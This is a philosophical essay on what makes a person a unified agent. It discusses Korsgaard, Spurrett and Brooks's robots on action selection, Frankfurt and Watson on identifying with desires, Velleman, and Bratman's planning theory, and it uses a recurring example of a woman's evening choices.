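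Korsgaard's view draws on Kant's idea that people can view themselves in two ways. They can study their behavior as something that has causes and that an observer may be able to predict, but as agents they have to see themselves as the source of their actions. Korsgaard therefore does not claim that a scientist would find a chooser in the brain. One objection is that a person might be unable to avoid regarding herself as one chooser and still be wrong. Korsgaard replies that calling this an illusion assumes that the observer's view has priority, which is the point in dispute. That seems a fair answer to the question of whose choice it was, but a weaker answer to the question of whether the person's deliberation controls her hands, because an observer can check that.

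### One life to lead

Korsgaard recognises that having the same body from breakfast until midnight is not enough to make the woman one agent all day. A series of short-lived agents could occupy that body in turn, each unified while it lasted. So she adds that most of what people care about takes time. Nobody can pursue a career or a friendship in an instant, and there would be little point in exercising for one's health if someone else were going to enjoy the benefit. Korsgaard reverses the usual view that people lead one life because they are one person: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

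Korsgaard at first describes the rational agents who might occupy her body one after another as cooperating, since each would need the others in order to have any kind of life. She then calls this description misleading because it assumes that the present self already has reasons of its own and needs a further reason to cooperate with later selves. To have reasons at all, the present self must identify with something, and what it identifies with may well extend into the future. Someone writing an application, for example, is doing something that will take hours to finish. Even a trivial action takes a little time, so Korsgaard finds no clear content in the idea of a merely present self.

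Korsgaard's argument is persuasive against a self with no future at all, but it does not establish how far ahead a self must look. A smoker who identifies with having a pleasant evening is committed only until the evening ends. Korsgaard says that people will very likely identify with longer projects, which is true of most people but weaker than the claim that they must.

This account also changes which connections over time matter most. Korsgaard thinks a person can change drastically and remain the same person if she brings about the change herself. Someone who overcame her cowardice with medication instead of practice would still be continuous with her earlier self, provided she chose the treatment because she wanted to be braver. A surgeon who altered her character without asking would break the continuity, even if the result were the same.

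### A state and not a nation

Parfit compared a person to a nation, which exists but is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Korsgaard thinks a state is a better comparison. In her usage, shared history and traditions make a group a nation, while a constitution and procedures for deciding make it a state. The citizens of a state have adopted a way to resolve conflicts and plan for the future, and they treat the decisions of certain people or bodies as the decisions of the whole. A nation can make itself into a state in this way, without any separate entity underlying it.

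Parfit could reply that this makes individual people unimportant, since groups can coordinate too. Korsgaard accepts that groups can be agents and that agents come in different sizes. In her view, the human body is the basic agent only because of present technology. She considers a society imagined by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which people over thirty are copied into new matter once a year. A series of these copies could carry out plans and keep up friendships, so by her account it would be one person. The body therefore matters to her argument because it is what people currently act with. Thompson's *Body as the Unity of Action* criticizes her later book for neglecting the body's part in unifying an agent.

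The comparison also shows a weakness in the claim that sharing a body forces unity. Korsgaard writes that people who occupy the same territory have an imperative need to form a state, and that psychological functions in the same body have an even more imperative need to become a unified person. But rival militias can occupy one country for decades without forming a state, even if they need one as urgently as she says and all suffer from the lack of it. Sharing a territory gives them a reason to unite, but is not enough to make them do so.

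### The final common path

The biological argument does not assume that the agent deliberates. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, imagines an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with one appendage for drinking, another for putting food in its mouth and a third for scratching its head. None of its activities would compete for the same limb, but the animal would have to be very large, and most of its parts would be idle most of the time. Real animals are more efficient because their limbs have many uses, but this means that some activities conflict. A dog cannot walk and scratch itself at the same time, so something has to determine when it does each.

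In *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906), the English physiologist Charles Sherrington described how nervous systems handle competing reflexes. Different reflexes may need the same muscles for incompatible movements, such as bending and straightening an arm. If signals for both reached the muscles at full strength, the arm would do neither and might be injured. Sherrington argued that the nerve pathways for competing reflexes converge before they reach the muscles, and that one reflex takes control where they meet, without blending with the other. He called the shared stretch the final common path. It is the last stage in the nervous system at which the competition can end.

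The biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly extended the idea from muscles to whole activities in "The behavioural final common path" (1975). Spurrett explains in *Time and the Decider* that they represented everything that affects an animal's behaviour as a space of causes, both external, such as the sight of food, and internal, such as a lack of water. They used a second space to represent mutually exclusive activities, arranged by which would displace which. From this they derived indifference curves, the lines that economists use to join combinations an agent ranks equally. They thought that an animal must rank its options on a common scale, and that it must do so at a point where all the relevant motives converge.

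In *Postcard from inside the black box* (2025), Spurrett responds to an article about questionable concepts of motivation in psychology. He agrees that some are questionable, but objects that the article's diagnosis and remedies both neglect the fact that all tendencies to act compete for the same finite degrees of freedom, the separate ways in which a body can move. Hunger and fear may have nothing else in common, but an animal cannot run toward food and away from a predator if both lie in the same direction. Spurrett calls this an economic problem in the strict sense, because the animal must allocate scarce means that have alternative uses.

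He does not conclude that every conflict goes through one gate. Eye movements come close to fitting that picture, because each eye has only six muscles and can point in only one direction at a time, and nerve signals correspond closely to movements when the head is still. Other body movements fit it less well. Taking off a pair of spectacles, for example, doesn't correspond to any fixed set of nerves and muscles, since some ways of doing it use the left elbow and others don't. Whether two movements conflict can also depend on how the animal is standing and what surfaces are nearby.

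Spurrett therefore follows the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, who in 1980 described the control of movement as a lattice hierarchy. In a lattice, the paths cross and rejoin, and the level at which a conflict must be resolved depends on which movements are involved, whereas a simple hierarchy would send every conflict to the same top level. When a person bends her elbow, a simple automatic connection relaxes the muscle that would straighten it. Tying a shoelace without falling over takes higher-level coordination and some learning.

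Spurrett also has a more general reason to doubt that there is a single point of decision. Signals take time to cross a nervous system, so a centre that waited for all the information before moving any part of the body would cause obvious delays, yet people keep walking while they work out whether to wave hello. He is drawn to the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's 2007 suggestion that the brain prepares several possible actions in parallel and may start one before working out all the details. On that account, choosing an action overlaps with specifying it, and the whole animal need not decide at any single moment.

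This is a difficulty for the idea that movement must have a single source. Animals do coordinate their movements, but they could do so by resolving many conflicts locally, each involving only part of the animal. Korsgaard can accept this because she describes an agent's unity as a practical matter, not as the work of a separate part. But it means that a body's movements are not evidence of a single decision.

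### Settling conflicts without a common scale

An animal that needs to settle a conflict could do so in several ways. A final common path could be a convenient place to compare values, but Spurrett points out that it could also contain a fixed order of reflexes or a switch between broad modes, such as resting and fleeing. A robot might use a table that lists which movement to make in each situation.

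In *Affording Affordances* (2018), Spurrett gives the example of a giant sea slug that will eat almost any animal matter, including other sea slugs and their eggs. It does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because its body releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. Nothing in the slug represents the eggs as precious or as bad to eat. The hormone protects the eggs, but it also makes the slug miss any other food nearby. An animal that could compare the options might eat the food and leave the eggs.

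The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines on similar lines and described them in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). He wanted each robot to have several goals and to adjust which ones it pursued to suit the circumstances. He built the robots in layers, each of which connected sensing directly to movement. The usual design at the time had a central system that received information from the sensors, worked out what to do and sent instructions to the motors.

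In the blog post *Important Sources* (2013), Spurrett discusses one robot whose first layer made it avoid objects. Brooks then added a layer that made it head for distant places it could see. The new layer steered the robot toward its target by sending commands to the old layer's motor controls. The old layer still made the robot swerve when it met an unexpected obstacle. The new layer monitored the robot's progress and sent fresh commands to bring it back on course. It needed no information about obstacles, because the old layer dealt with them.

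The designer of this robot gave avoidance a kind of priority by letting the old layer turn the robot away whatever its target is. No part of the robot calculates how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision. In other cases, one layer blocks or replaces another's signal under certain conditions, much as the slug's hormone blocks eating. Brooks denied that his robots had any central control and described each as "a collection of competing behaviors" that only an observer would see as guided by one purpose. Commands from both layers must still meet at the motors, so the robot has something like Sherrington's path, but nothing in it weighs the goals against each other.

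Altman and Kien (1989) compared one of Brooks's robots with their own model of how insects choose between behaviours, and found that neither had a command centre issuing orders. The insect's behaviour was a consensus of activity in several centres. Even without central command, some arrangements work better than others. Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, tested artificial agents with many conflicting goals in a fast-changing simulated world. An agent that organised its reactions in a hierarchy did better than agents whose behaviours all ran in parallel. Her result favours giving behaviours some order, but it does not show that the order has to come from a common scale.

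Brooks held that an agent can be intelligent without representing anything. In *Robots in casinos*, Kaye and Spurrett (2016) concluded that this position conflicts with the claim that efficient choice requires a common currency. If intelligence includes selecting actions efficiently, at least one of the two claims must be revised.

The robots show that an agent can have several goals and keep moving without a scale of value, but they are weaker evidence that it can choose efficiently. Brooks often said that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot can look at an obstacle instead of consulting a map. Spurrett replies that an animal can't learn how much it needs a drink by looking at a pool of water. He also rejects the objection that representing values would cause a bottleneck, because processing a few values takes far less work than processing a detailed model of the world,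 and competing movements have to converge somewhere whether or not values are represented. His reply seems right for an animal whose needs vary a great deal, but a robot with two goals and a charged battery may lose very little by leaving values out.

### What scarcity can force

Two neighbours share a car with one key, which they keep between their front doors. Whoever takes the key drives, so they never fight over the steering wheel. But one neighbour might already be out getting ice cream when the other needs the car for a hospital appointment. If they traded hours at a steady rate, so that the car usually went to whoever needed it more, they would use it better but still be two people. They would come closer to being one agent, at least where the car is concerned, if they decided together where it should go and each accepted the decision as their own.

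The same three results are possible inside one body. The animal's drives might no longer trigger incompatible movements at once. They might also trade off in an orderly way, so that the animal gives up a little food for a lot of safety but not the reverse. Or the animal might be one agent, with a point of view from which the choice is its own. Arguments from scarcity become confusing when someone infers one of these results from another without further premises.

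Of the various kinds of unity, having only one body comes closest to forcing the avoidance of jamming, where opposing muscles tense against each other. Jamming can happen, but an animal that often tensed opposing muscles at full strength would not live long. Animals that survive will therefore have some way to prevent jamming, whether or not they can deliberate. Gallistel's lattice suggests that they may prevent it separately for different movements.

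Scarcity makes orderly trade-offs useful but not necessary. The sea slug, for example, wastes opportunities and still reproduces. The brain halves that Korsgaard imagines only need to reach some decision, and they could do that by taking turns.

Without the standpoint of the deliberator, the argument does not show that there is one agent. Someone could object that an animal is one agent because its movements fit together, and Korsgaard herself says that a hunting animal stalking her prey knows, in a practical sense, exactly what she is doing. But if "one agent" means only that the movements fit together, the claim adds nothing to the absence of jamming, and Brooks's robot would qualify too. A shared body is not enough to explain agency in the stronger sense, where the choice belongs to the agent and not just to whichever drive prevailed.

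Korsgaard's appeal to deliberation explains unity, but only in beings that deliberate. It also gives the body a smaller role than the slogan about one body suggests. An agent with one body, like a committee with one budget, can't put off choosing, but its principle of choice unifies it.

### The evening in one body

Having one body prevents the woman from both working at her desk and travelling to the hospital at six o'clock, but it doesn't guarantee that she will do either. Even with her muscles working together perfectly well all evening, she might sit in her chair, unable to decide, until half past nine, when it would be too late to finish the application or make the visit before midnight.

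The shortage of limbs matters even less to her smoking. She can hold a cigarette while she reads over her application, so the craving hardly competes with the work. Her resolve not to smoke does compete with the craving, since only one of them can control her hand. But her wish not to *want* a cigarette doesn't require control of any muscle, so no conflict over movement could satisfy or defeat it.

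Korsgaard can add that giving up smoking takes time. If the woman still thinks of herself at nine o'clock as someone who is giving up, the ranking she made at breakfast is part of what she is now doing, and she has a reason to respect it. But she could also think of herself as someone enjoying a free evening, which would give her a reason to smoke. She could be either person with the same body, so having only one body does not determine which she should be.

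## The view that the agent settles conflicts by taking sides

The woman with the free evening craves a cigarette and wishes she did not, and she sides with the wish. Harry Frankfurt built an account of what it is to be a person around cases like hers, beginning with his essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He argues that a person settles a conflict between desires by siding with one of them, which makes that desire her own in a way that its rival is not. Philosophers call this endorsing a desire or identifying with it.

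### Three addicts

A desire to smoke is a first-order desire because its object is an action, while the woman's wish not to have that desire is a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her will. Not every second-order desire concerns the will. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, mentions Frankfurt's example of a man who is curious about addiction. He wants to crave heroin, but he may not want the craving to make him take any. If he did, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

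Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict also wants not to take the drug, and he wants that desire to win. When the craving wins anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him (Frankfurt, quoted in Pomona College course notes). The second addict is a wanton, someone with no second-order volitions. He may also want not to take the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt does not count him as a person. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely.

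All three men might take the same dose at the same moment, so Frankfurt's account is mainly about whose action it is and doesn't predict which desire will win. The unwilling addict takes the drug even though he has sided against his desire for it. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes a later essay in which Frankfurt accepts this. Taking sides settles which desire the person prefers as his motive, but leaves a conflict between the person and the desire he has rejected.

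A person can side with a desire without much enthusiasm or even much thought. In the lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) allows that people may accept their motives with approval or in weary resignation, and he thinks they usually do so without noticing. The exceptions are states such as an obsessive thought or a sudden impulse to jump out of a window. He compares these to twitches and spasms, which occur in a person's body without being movements she makes.

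### Ranking a desire low and casting it out

Many philosophers think that wanting to do something always gives a person at least a weak reason to do it. Frankfurt replies that a desire gives her only a problem to deal with. She can either accept the desire and rank it among her priorities, perhaps very low, or refuse it any place among them.

His example is a father who suddenly wants to kill the son he loves. Firing a pistol at the boy would satisfy the desire, but it would be absurd to say that the father has a slight reason to fire, which is outweighed by his reasons for keeping his son alive. Watson draws the same distinction with two men who abstain from sex. One sees some value in sex but thinks celibacy would fulfil him more, so he gives something up. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by abstaining.

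The difference matters when the agent can't act on her first choice. If the hospital stops admitting visitors, the woman will go back to her application, because she had ranked it second. Peeters discusses another of Frankfurt's examples, a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement and notices a jealous desire to injure him. If the man has cast out the jealous desire, he won't consider injuring his acquaintance the next best thing if he can't compliment him.

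Rejecting a desire is hard to explain on the view that an agent settles conflicts by adding up values on one scale. A penalty on the cigarette leaves the pleasure of smoking in the sum, but once a smoker has rejected her desire to smoke, it is not counted at all. A defender of the scale can reply that her brain may go on weighing the craving whether or not she has disowned it. Frankfurt could agree, since he says a rejected desire may prove irresistible, in which case it rules her like a tyrant, without authority. The scale might then describe what moves her, while her rejection of the craving affects what she counts as a reason.

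Watson grants that an unsatisfied craving is unpleasant and distracting, which gives a person a reason to get rid of it. But satisfying the craving is only one way to do that. For example, if the woman sees nothing good in smoking, a nicotine patch that removed the craving would serve her just as well as a cigarette, but someone who valued smoking would think the patch a poor substitute.

### Watson's regress

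Watson's main objection is that the side the person takes seems to have no special authority. The unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving is also a desire, so adding it to the conflict seems only to increase the number of competing desires. He might also have several second-order desires and not care which of them prevailed, and then he would be a wanton about those desires too.

1. Having a desire does not make it fully a person's own. She has to side with it.
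2. To side with a desire is to have a higher-order desire in its favour.
3. A higher-order desire is a desire, so by the first step she has to side with it too.
4. She therefore needs a desire of a still higher order, and so on without end.

Frankfurt had anticipated this in 1971. He said that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to ask a question doesn't answer it. He also pointed out that if commitment is what settles the conflict, the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary, since a person could simply commit herself to a course of action without forming any desires about her desires.

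In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who adds a column of figures can always check the result again, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person can stop reviewing her desires when she finds no conflict and expects none. Peeters quotes Frankfurt as concluding that her decision makes the desire fully her own, so that she "constitutes" herself by deciding.

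The comparison with checking a sum explains why stopping can be reasonable, but it does not fit well with the claim that the woman's decision makes a desire her own. A sum has a correct answer before anyone checks it, and checking is a way to find that answer. If the woman already had a true preference between the craving and the wish, she would be discovering which was her own, not making it so by deciding. If she had no such preference, it is unclear what she was checking in her review.

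Frankfurt tried again in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), without relying on a decision. He proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with having it, and he defined satisfaction as the absence of any tendency to change her condition. An absence is not another desire, so she doesn't have to endorse it, and the regress stops. Peeters objects that this conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. A smoker might have no tendency to change because she is too depressed to care. Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the absence result from her appreciation of her own state. That seems sensible, but it shifts the authority to her appreciation, and a critic can ask what makes that appreciation her own.

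Watson's own proposal begins with what a person values. He thinks people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. Their second-order volitions come afterwards. If the woman judges that she has good reasons not to smoke, she has the same reasons for wanting her desire to abstain to prevail. For Watson, she is free to the extent that her judgments of what is best determine what she does.

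Watson also answers the question of what makes an agent's values her own. She can reject some of them, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps. If she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. This answer is better than Frankfurt's early ones because it explains why such questions have to stop somewhere. But it doesn't show that the agent has a single standpoint, and Watson admits that a person may have value conflicts she cannot resolve.

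Values can also be hard to tell from other motives. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may still feel averse to it, and even call it wicked, after she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson counts this aversion as a desire she happens to have, not as one of her values. Another difficulty is that people sometimes eagerly do things they do not think best, such as staying out dancing the night before an exam. If they do this freely and without reservations, what people judge best does not always show which side they are on.

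### Velleman's search for the agent

David Velleman thought that Frankfurt's difficulty affected the whole theory of action. On the usual causal account, a person's attitudes cause her movements, and they could apparently do so without her taking part. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman described the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in *Agency and Alienation*).

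His strategy was to ask what an agent contributes to an action and then look for a mental state that makes the same contribution. When a person deliberates, she reviews her motives and supports one of them, so the mental state must direct the review and affect its outcome. Notes from the University of Notre Dame give two reasons why this state cannot itself be open to review. First, if it were, she might fail to identify with it. Second, the agent always carries out the review, so whatever plays her part must do the reviewing.

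Velleman concluded that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this part. Suppose, for illustration, that the woman's craving has a strength of 5 and her desire to abstain a strength of 4. With only these two desires, she would smoke. But if she also sees that she has better reasons to abstain, and her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds 2 to that side, she abstains by 6 to 5. Reflection could therefore let a weaker motive prevail without anything in her mind besides motives and beliefs.

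Watson's complaint about extra contenders seems to apply here too, since the desire to act in accordance with reasons is one more force. Velleman answers that she can't step back from this desire as she can from the craving, because if she asks whether she should act in accordance with reasons, she is already looking for a reason. This makes the desire special, but perhaps without making it the agent herself. A man with a compulsion to check things might be unable to examine the compulsion without checking it, and nobody would conclude that the compulsion was the man himself. Velleman would say that the compulsion does not play the agent's role, because it does not weigh the man's other motives as reasons. That reply is fair if being an agent consists in having something that plays this role.

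*Agency and Alienation* rejects that assumption. It holds that the usual causal account is mistaken from the start, and that philosophers should consider an agent's place in the world instead of searching for her among her mental states. If this is right, Velleman's problem disappears, but philosophers would still need to explain how thinking about reasons can change what a person does. His proposal could partly explain that even if the motive he describes is not the agent.

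### Wholeheartedness and repression

Frankfurt's ideal is wholeheartedness, in which a person takes one side of an inner conflict without reservation. He regards ambivalence, in which she is drawn both ways and cannot settle on a side, as a disease of the will. In "Identification and Identity", Velleman argued that the disease is instead the attempt to take one side, which Frankfurt treats as the cure.

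Velleman's evidence is the case of a patient of Sigmund Freud's with an obsessional neurosis, known as the Rat Man because of his terrifying thoughts about rats. The Rat Man both loved and hated his father. According to Freud, the Rat Man repressed the hatred and acknowledged only the love. As Peeters explains, Velleman thinks this repression made him ill, because it kept the two emotions from mixing and left them to pull him violently in opposite directions. Velleman sees little difference between repressing the hatred and treating it as an outlaw, as Frankfurt recommends. He suspects that people find Frankfurt's account attractive because they like to imagine that they consist only of the motives they approve of.

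Frankfurt replied in 2002 that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, while a person can reject a desire and remain fully aware of it. The distinction is sound, since a recovering alcoholic may admit every day that he wants to drink and still refuse to let that desire influence what he does. But Frankfurt did not keep to it. In the lectures he gave two years later, he says that people push unacceptable desires away through a kind of psychic immune response, sometimes without being aware of it, and put up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against them. Velleman's description seems accurate at least for such cases.

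The case of the Rat Man suggests that a person can appear to have settled a conflict when she has only stopped paying attention to it, and that the two may feel the same to her. It doesn't show that rejecting a desire generally does harm, because it involves only one patient and Velleman's conclusion depends on Freud's explanation of the illness. Other writers go further and defend ambivalence itself, as Lippitt (2015) does for some kinds of forgiveness in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*.

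### Combat and constitution

Christine Korsgaard had earlier argued that a person needs unity because she has only one body to act with. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she gave a fuller account of that unity, contrasting two models of the soul. On the combat model, reason and the desires are forces that fight, and the strongest determines what the person does. Korsgaard objects that this leaves nothing for the person to be. If she is only the place where the fight happens, the outcome isn't her doing. If she is one of the fighters, one part of her has beaten the others, and it is still unclear why the result counts as the act of the whole person.

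On Korsgaard's constitutional model, which she finds in Plato's comparison of the soul to a city, appetite makes proposals, reason decides whether to act on them, and spirit carries out the decision. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, explains the idea with a political example. If a Canadian commentator demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself. If the foreign minister demands it, Canada demands it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister authority to speak for the country. The minister does not have to be stronger or louder than the commentator. In the same way, a decision by reason is the person's own because of reason's role in her constitution, even if a desire later overpowers it.

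The model offers a way to stop Watson's regress. A principle for choosing between desires need not be another desire, just as a rule for counting votes is not another vote. Korsgaard argues that if a person did not identify with the principle, it would be a third force in her that happened to help one side, and she would only be watching the conflict.

Garnett doubts that the principle is different enough from a desire to support this argument. Someone who identifies with a higher-order desire also feels that it expresses him, because that is what identifying with it means. Korsgaard might answer that he could step back from this desire and see it as one more force, but he could do the same with a principle. Garnett thinks that in practice people stop reflecting when they have to act, and then act on whatever principle or desire they have not yet stepped back from.

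Garnett's best example comes from Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has better reasons to give up her child for adoption than to keep it. But when it is time to sign the papers, she finds that she cannot, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, and she isn't acting on a general principle, since she need not want other mothers to do the same or expect to do it herself with another child. Korsgaard's argument implies that she is not an agent here, which is hard to believe, because few decisions could be more fully a person's own.

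### How much unity action requires

Korsgaard holds that unity is a constitutive standard of action, meaning that nothing counts as an action unless it meets the standard to some degree. She compares this to the standards for a house, where a leaking house is a bad house but a heap of bricks is not a house at all. Similarly, a person who acts badly is imperfectly unified, and a creature with no unity would only be a heap of impulses. Her account therefore requires unity to come in degrees.

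Garnett replies that Korsgaard calls a person unified in two senses. In the thin sense, a person is unified if she has any constitution, meaning any principle that lets part of her speak for the whole. In the more substantial sense, her constitution must also be a good one that holds her together well. Korsgaard's argument about choosing between desires shows at most that action requires thin unity, and she needs a further argument to show that it requires the more substantial kind.

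One of Korsgaard's own examples shows how hard the second sense is to define. Jeremy, a student, sits down to prepare for an exam, feels restless and goes out for a walk. A book in a shop window draws him inside, but before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer, and his head hurts too much to study. Korsgaard says each of Jeremy's impulses undercuts the one before, so he is almost incapable of effective action.

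Garnett points out that Jeremy does have a principle, to act on his strongest current desire, and follows it all evening. He lacks a lasting commitment to any particular aim, such as passing the exam. But that cannot be what makes him disunified in Korsgaard's sense, because she thinks a tyrant, who ruthlessly pursues a single aim, is even less unified. Even a just person could have an evening like Jeremy's. The book might be a rare edition he wants to give his father, and Neil might be someone he is in love with, so each change of plan would have been reasonable when he made it.

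Korsgaard takes another example, about conflict over time, from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, intends to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them, but he expects to become more conservative with age. So he signs a contract now that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles rather than as reasons. Garnett answers that a perfectly virtuous woman with strong evidence that she will later become corrupt might have a duty to take similar precautions. She would be divided over time, but this would not show that she was failing to act.

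Some divisions within an agent may even be useful. Garnett notes that republican constitutions separate the powers of government on purpose and are not defective for doing so. He suggests that an agent's unity may be like cleverness or agility, which an agent is better for having but can lack. He doesn't prove that action never requires this more substantial unity. But until someone shows that it does, it is more reasonable to think that action requires only enough organisation for a choice to count as the agent's, and that any further unity is an ideal.

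### The craving at nine o'clock

Taking sides does not help the woman choose between the application and the visit. She endorses both desires, so she has to rank them on some other basis. She can take sides against the craving, but wishing not to have it doesn't by itself settle whether she wants to resist it tonight. She might hate being a smoker and still be willing to smoke one more cigarette. If she has taken sides against the craving and smokes anyway, however, she acts against her will, and the pleasure of the cigarette does not count at all in favour of smoking.

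By nine o'clock she may think that smoking would be a good idea after all. Watson warns that a desire can influence people's judgment, so that they approve of its object only while they feel the desire and regret their approval later. If that is happening to her, what she thinks at nine is a poor guide to what she values. But she might also have changed her mind, and she could find it hard to tell which has happened.

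Frankfurt says that caring about something includes wanting to keep wanting it, and being ready to strengthen the desire if it begins to fade. So a smoker who cares about quitting has a motive at breakfast to protect her resolve against the evening's craving. This motive lasts only as long as she cares. If at nine that evening she no longer cares about quitting, and has no reservations about her craving, she can smoke wholeheartedly, and her decision at breakfast has no authority over her.

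## The view that plans and bargains hold an agent together over time

There are two theories about how the woman's resolution at breakfast not to smoke could still count at nine in the evening, even if she no longer cares about quitting. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks it can because people are planners. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks people keep a resolution when breaking it would make them lose confidence that they'll keep it later.

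### Plans for creatures with little time

Bratman set out his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Ally (2025) explains in *Action, Reason and Will* that Bratman treated intention as a distinct state of mind and held that a person's intentions bear directly on whether her actions are rational.

His argument starts from human limits. An agent that could calculate instantly might work out the best thing to do at every moment and never plan. People think slowly, and they have to fit what they do now to what they will do later and to what other people are doing. If the woman reconsidered her whole evening every time she looked up from her desk, she would have no time for the application. Her brother can't expect her at seven unless she can tell him at six where she will be.

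Suppose that she decides at six to visit him. Her plan is partial because she hasn't worked out how to get there, and the decision gives her that problem to solve. The decision also filters her options. If a friend invites her to dinner at seven, she doesn't have to weigh the invitation, because she can't accept and still make the visit. This is so even though she might enjoy the dinner more than anything else she could do tonight. When the bus comes, she gets on without deciding again whether to go.

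Bratman holds intentions to standards that desires don't have to meet. A person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if her beliefs are true. She should also intend the means she thinks necessary to do what she intends. If the woman intends to visit her brother and believes that only the 6:20 bus will get her there, she has to intend to catch it or give up the visit. Intentions should also be fairly stable. A call from the hospital saying the ward has closed is a good reason to reconsider, but a passing doubt at the bus stop usually isn't.

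The demand for consistency separates intending from wanting. Williams's Tom wanted each of two marriages but not both. If he had intended each of them, he would have needed a plan that included both. Bratman allows that a person may aim at two targets she knows she can't both hit, as when she plays two linked video games, but he denies that she intends to hit each one.

### Policies about what counts as a reason

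A plan for one evening doesn't settle how much the woman's craving should matter when she makes that plan. Bratman addresses this with policies, which are intentions about situations that keep coming up. Some policies concern what to do, such as phoning her brother on Sundays. Others concern how much weight to give a consideration in deciding what to do. The woman might have a policy of giving the pleasure of smoking no weight. She would still feel the craving, but she would no longer treat it as a reason.

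Watson had objected to Frankfurt that the desire by which an agent takes sides is just one more desire in the conflict. Bratman tries to explain the authority that such a desire lacks by what policies do over time. His essay *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the facts that adult humans reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as lasting agents who start and finish long projects. A policy about how much weight to give a desire plays a part in all three. The English philosopher John Locke explained a person's continued existence by psychological links such as memory, and Bratman points out that plans create links of the same sort. If the woman adopted her policy in January, she refuses a cigarette in March because of that decision, and she expects to refuse one in June.

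This answers Watson better than pointing out that one desire is about another, because a policy, unlike a passing craving, organises months of thought and action. But a policy can organise someone's life even if he would not choose it. A man brought up to distrust pleasure might give it no weight for forty years and sometimes wish he could stop. Bratman also requires that the person be satisfied with the policy, meaning that none of their other policies of this kind conflicts with it. The man could meet that condition simply because he has never formed a policy against the one he grew up with.

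Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, separates Bratman's early defence of stable intentions, which rested on their usefulness, from his later concern with whether an action is attributable to the agent. Hinchman thinks that planning can be useful without making the action attributable to the agent, and mentions an unwilling addict who plans. Such an addict might save his wages, arrange to meet a dealer on Friday and turn down other engagements, all to satisfy a craving he disowns. His planning would explain how he gets the drug, but it would not make getting it his own project.

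### Kolodny's doubt

It is useful to be someone whose plans are consistent, but an agent may not always have a reason to make them consistent, because a habit that is useful in general can be pointless on a particular occasion. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar complaint about moralists who keep a useful rule even when breaking it would do more good.

Niko Kolodny directed the complaint at consistency itself in a series of papers between 2005 and 2008. Suppose the woman intends both to finish the application and to visit her brother, and knows she can't do both. She is clearly making a mistake. Kolodny thinks the mistake lies in one of the two intentions considered on its own. She has no good reason to intend something she is bound to fail at, and if she tries to do both she may waste the evening. Once she has taken those reasons into account, he sees no further reason to make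 her intentions consistent. He calls what she would gain by doing so "psychic tidiness", and doubts that it is worth having for its own sake, as friendship and knowledge are.

Kolodny's doubt matters most where inconsistency does no harm. Suppose the woman holds both intentions for one minute, while she looks for her keys, and is certain to drop one before it affects anything. If Kolodny is right, her inconsistency during that minute doesn't need correcting.

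Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, concedes that the usefulness of planning cannot fully explain why its norms have force in the particular case. He adds that the norms track what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself. A person governs herself only if she has taken a stand on the question she faces, and someone who intends both to stay at her desk and to go out has not taken a stand on how to spend the evening. Consistency would then be part of self-government, which people have reason to want.

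The reply explains why inconsistent intentions seem worse than an untidy desk, but it makes the reason for consistency only as strong as the reason for governing oneself in the matter at hand, which is slight when the matter is one minute in the hall. It also assumes that an agent needs a single standpoint on her life. The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that agents have to be so well integrated, and Bratman acknowledges this as a deep challenge to his approach.

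### Keeping a resolution after a change of mind

Governing oneself over time takes more than governing oneself at each moment. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) discusses Sartre's example of a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Bratman supposes that the two options are not comparable, so neither outweighs the other. The man decides to stay, but later he reconsiders and, having learned nothing new, decides to fight. Each decision fits something he values, so he governs himself each time he decides. But he has cut the connection between his earlier and later intentions, and Bratman thinks this makes him less self-governing over the period as a whole.

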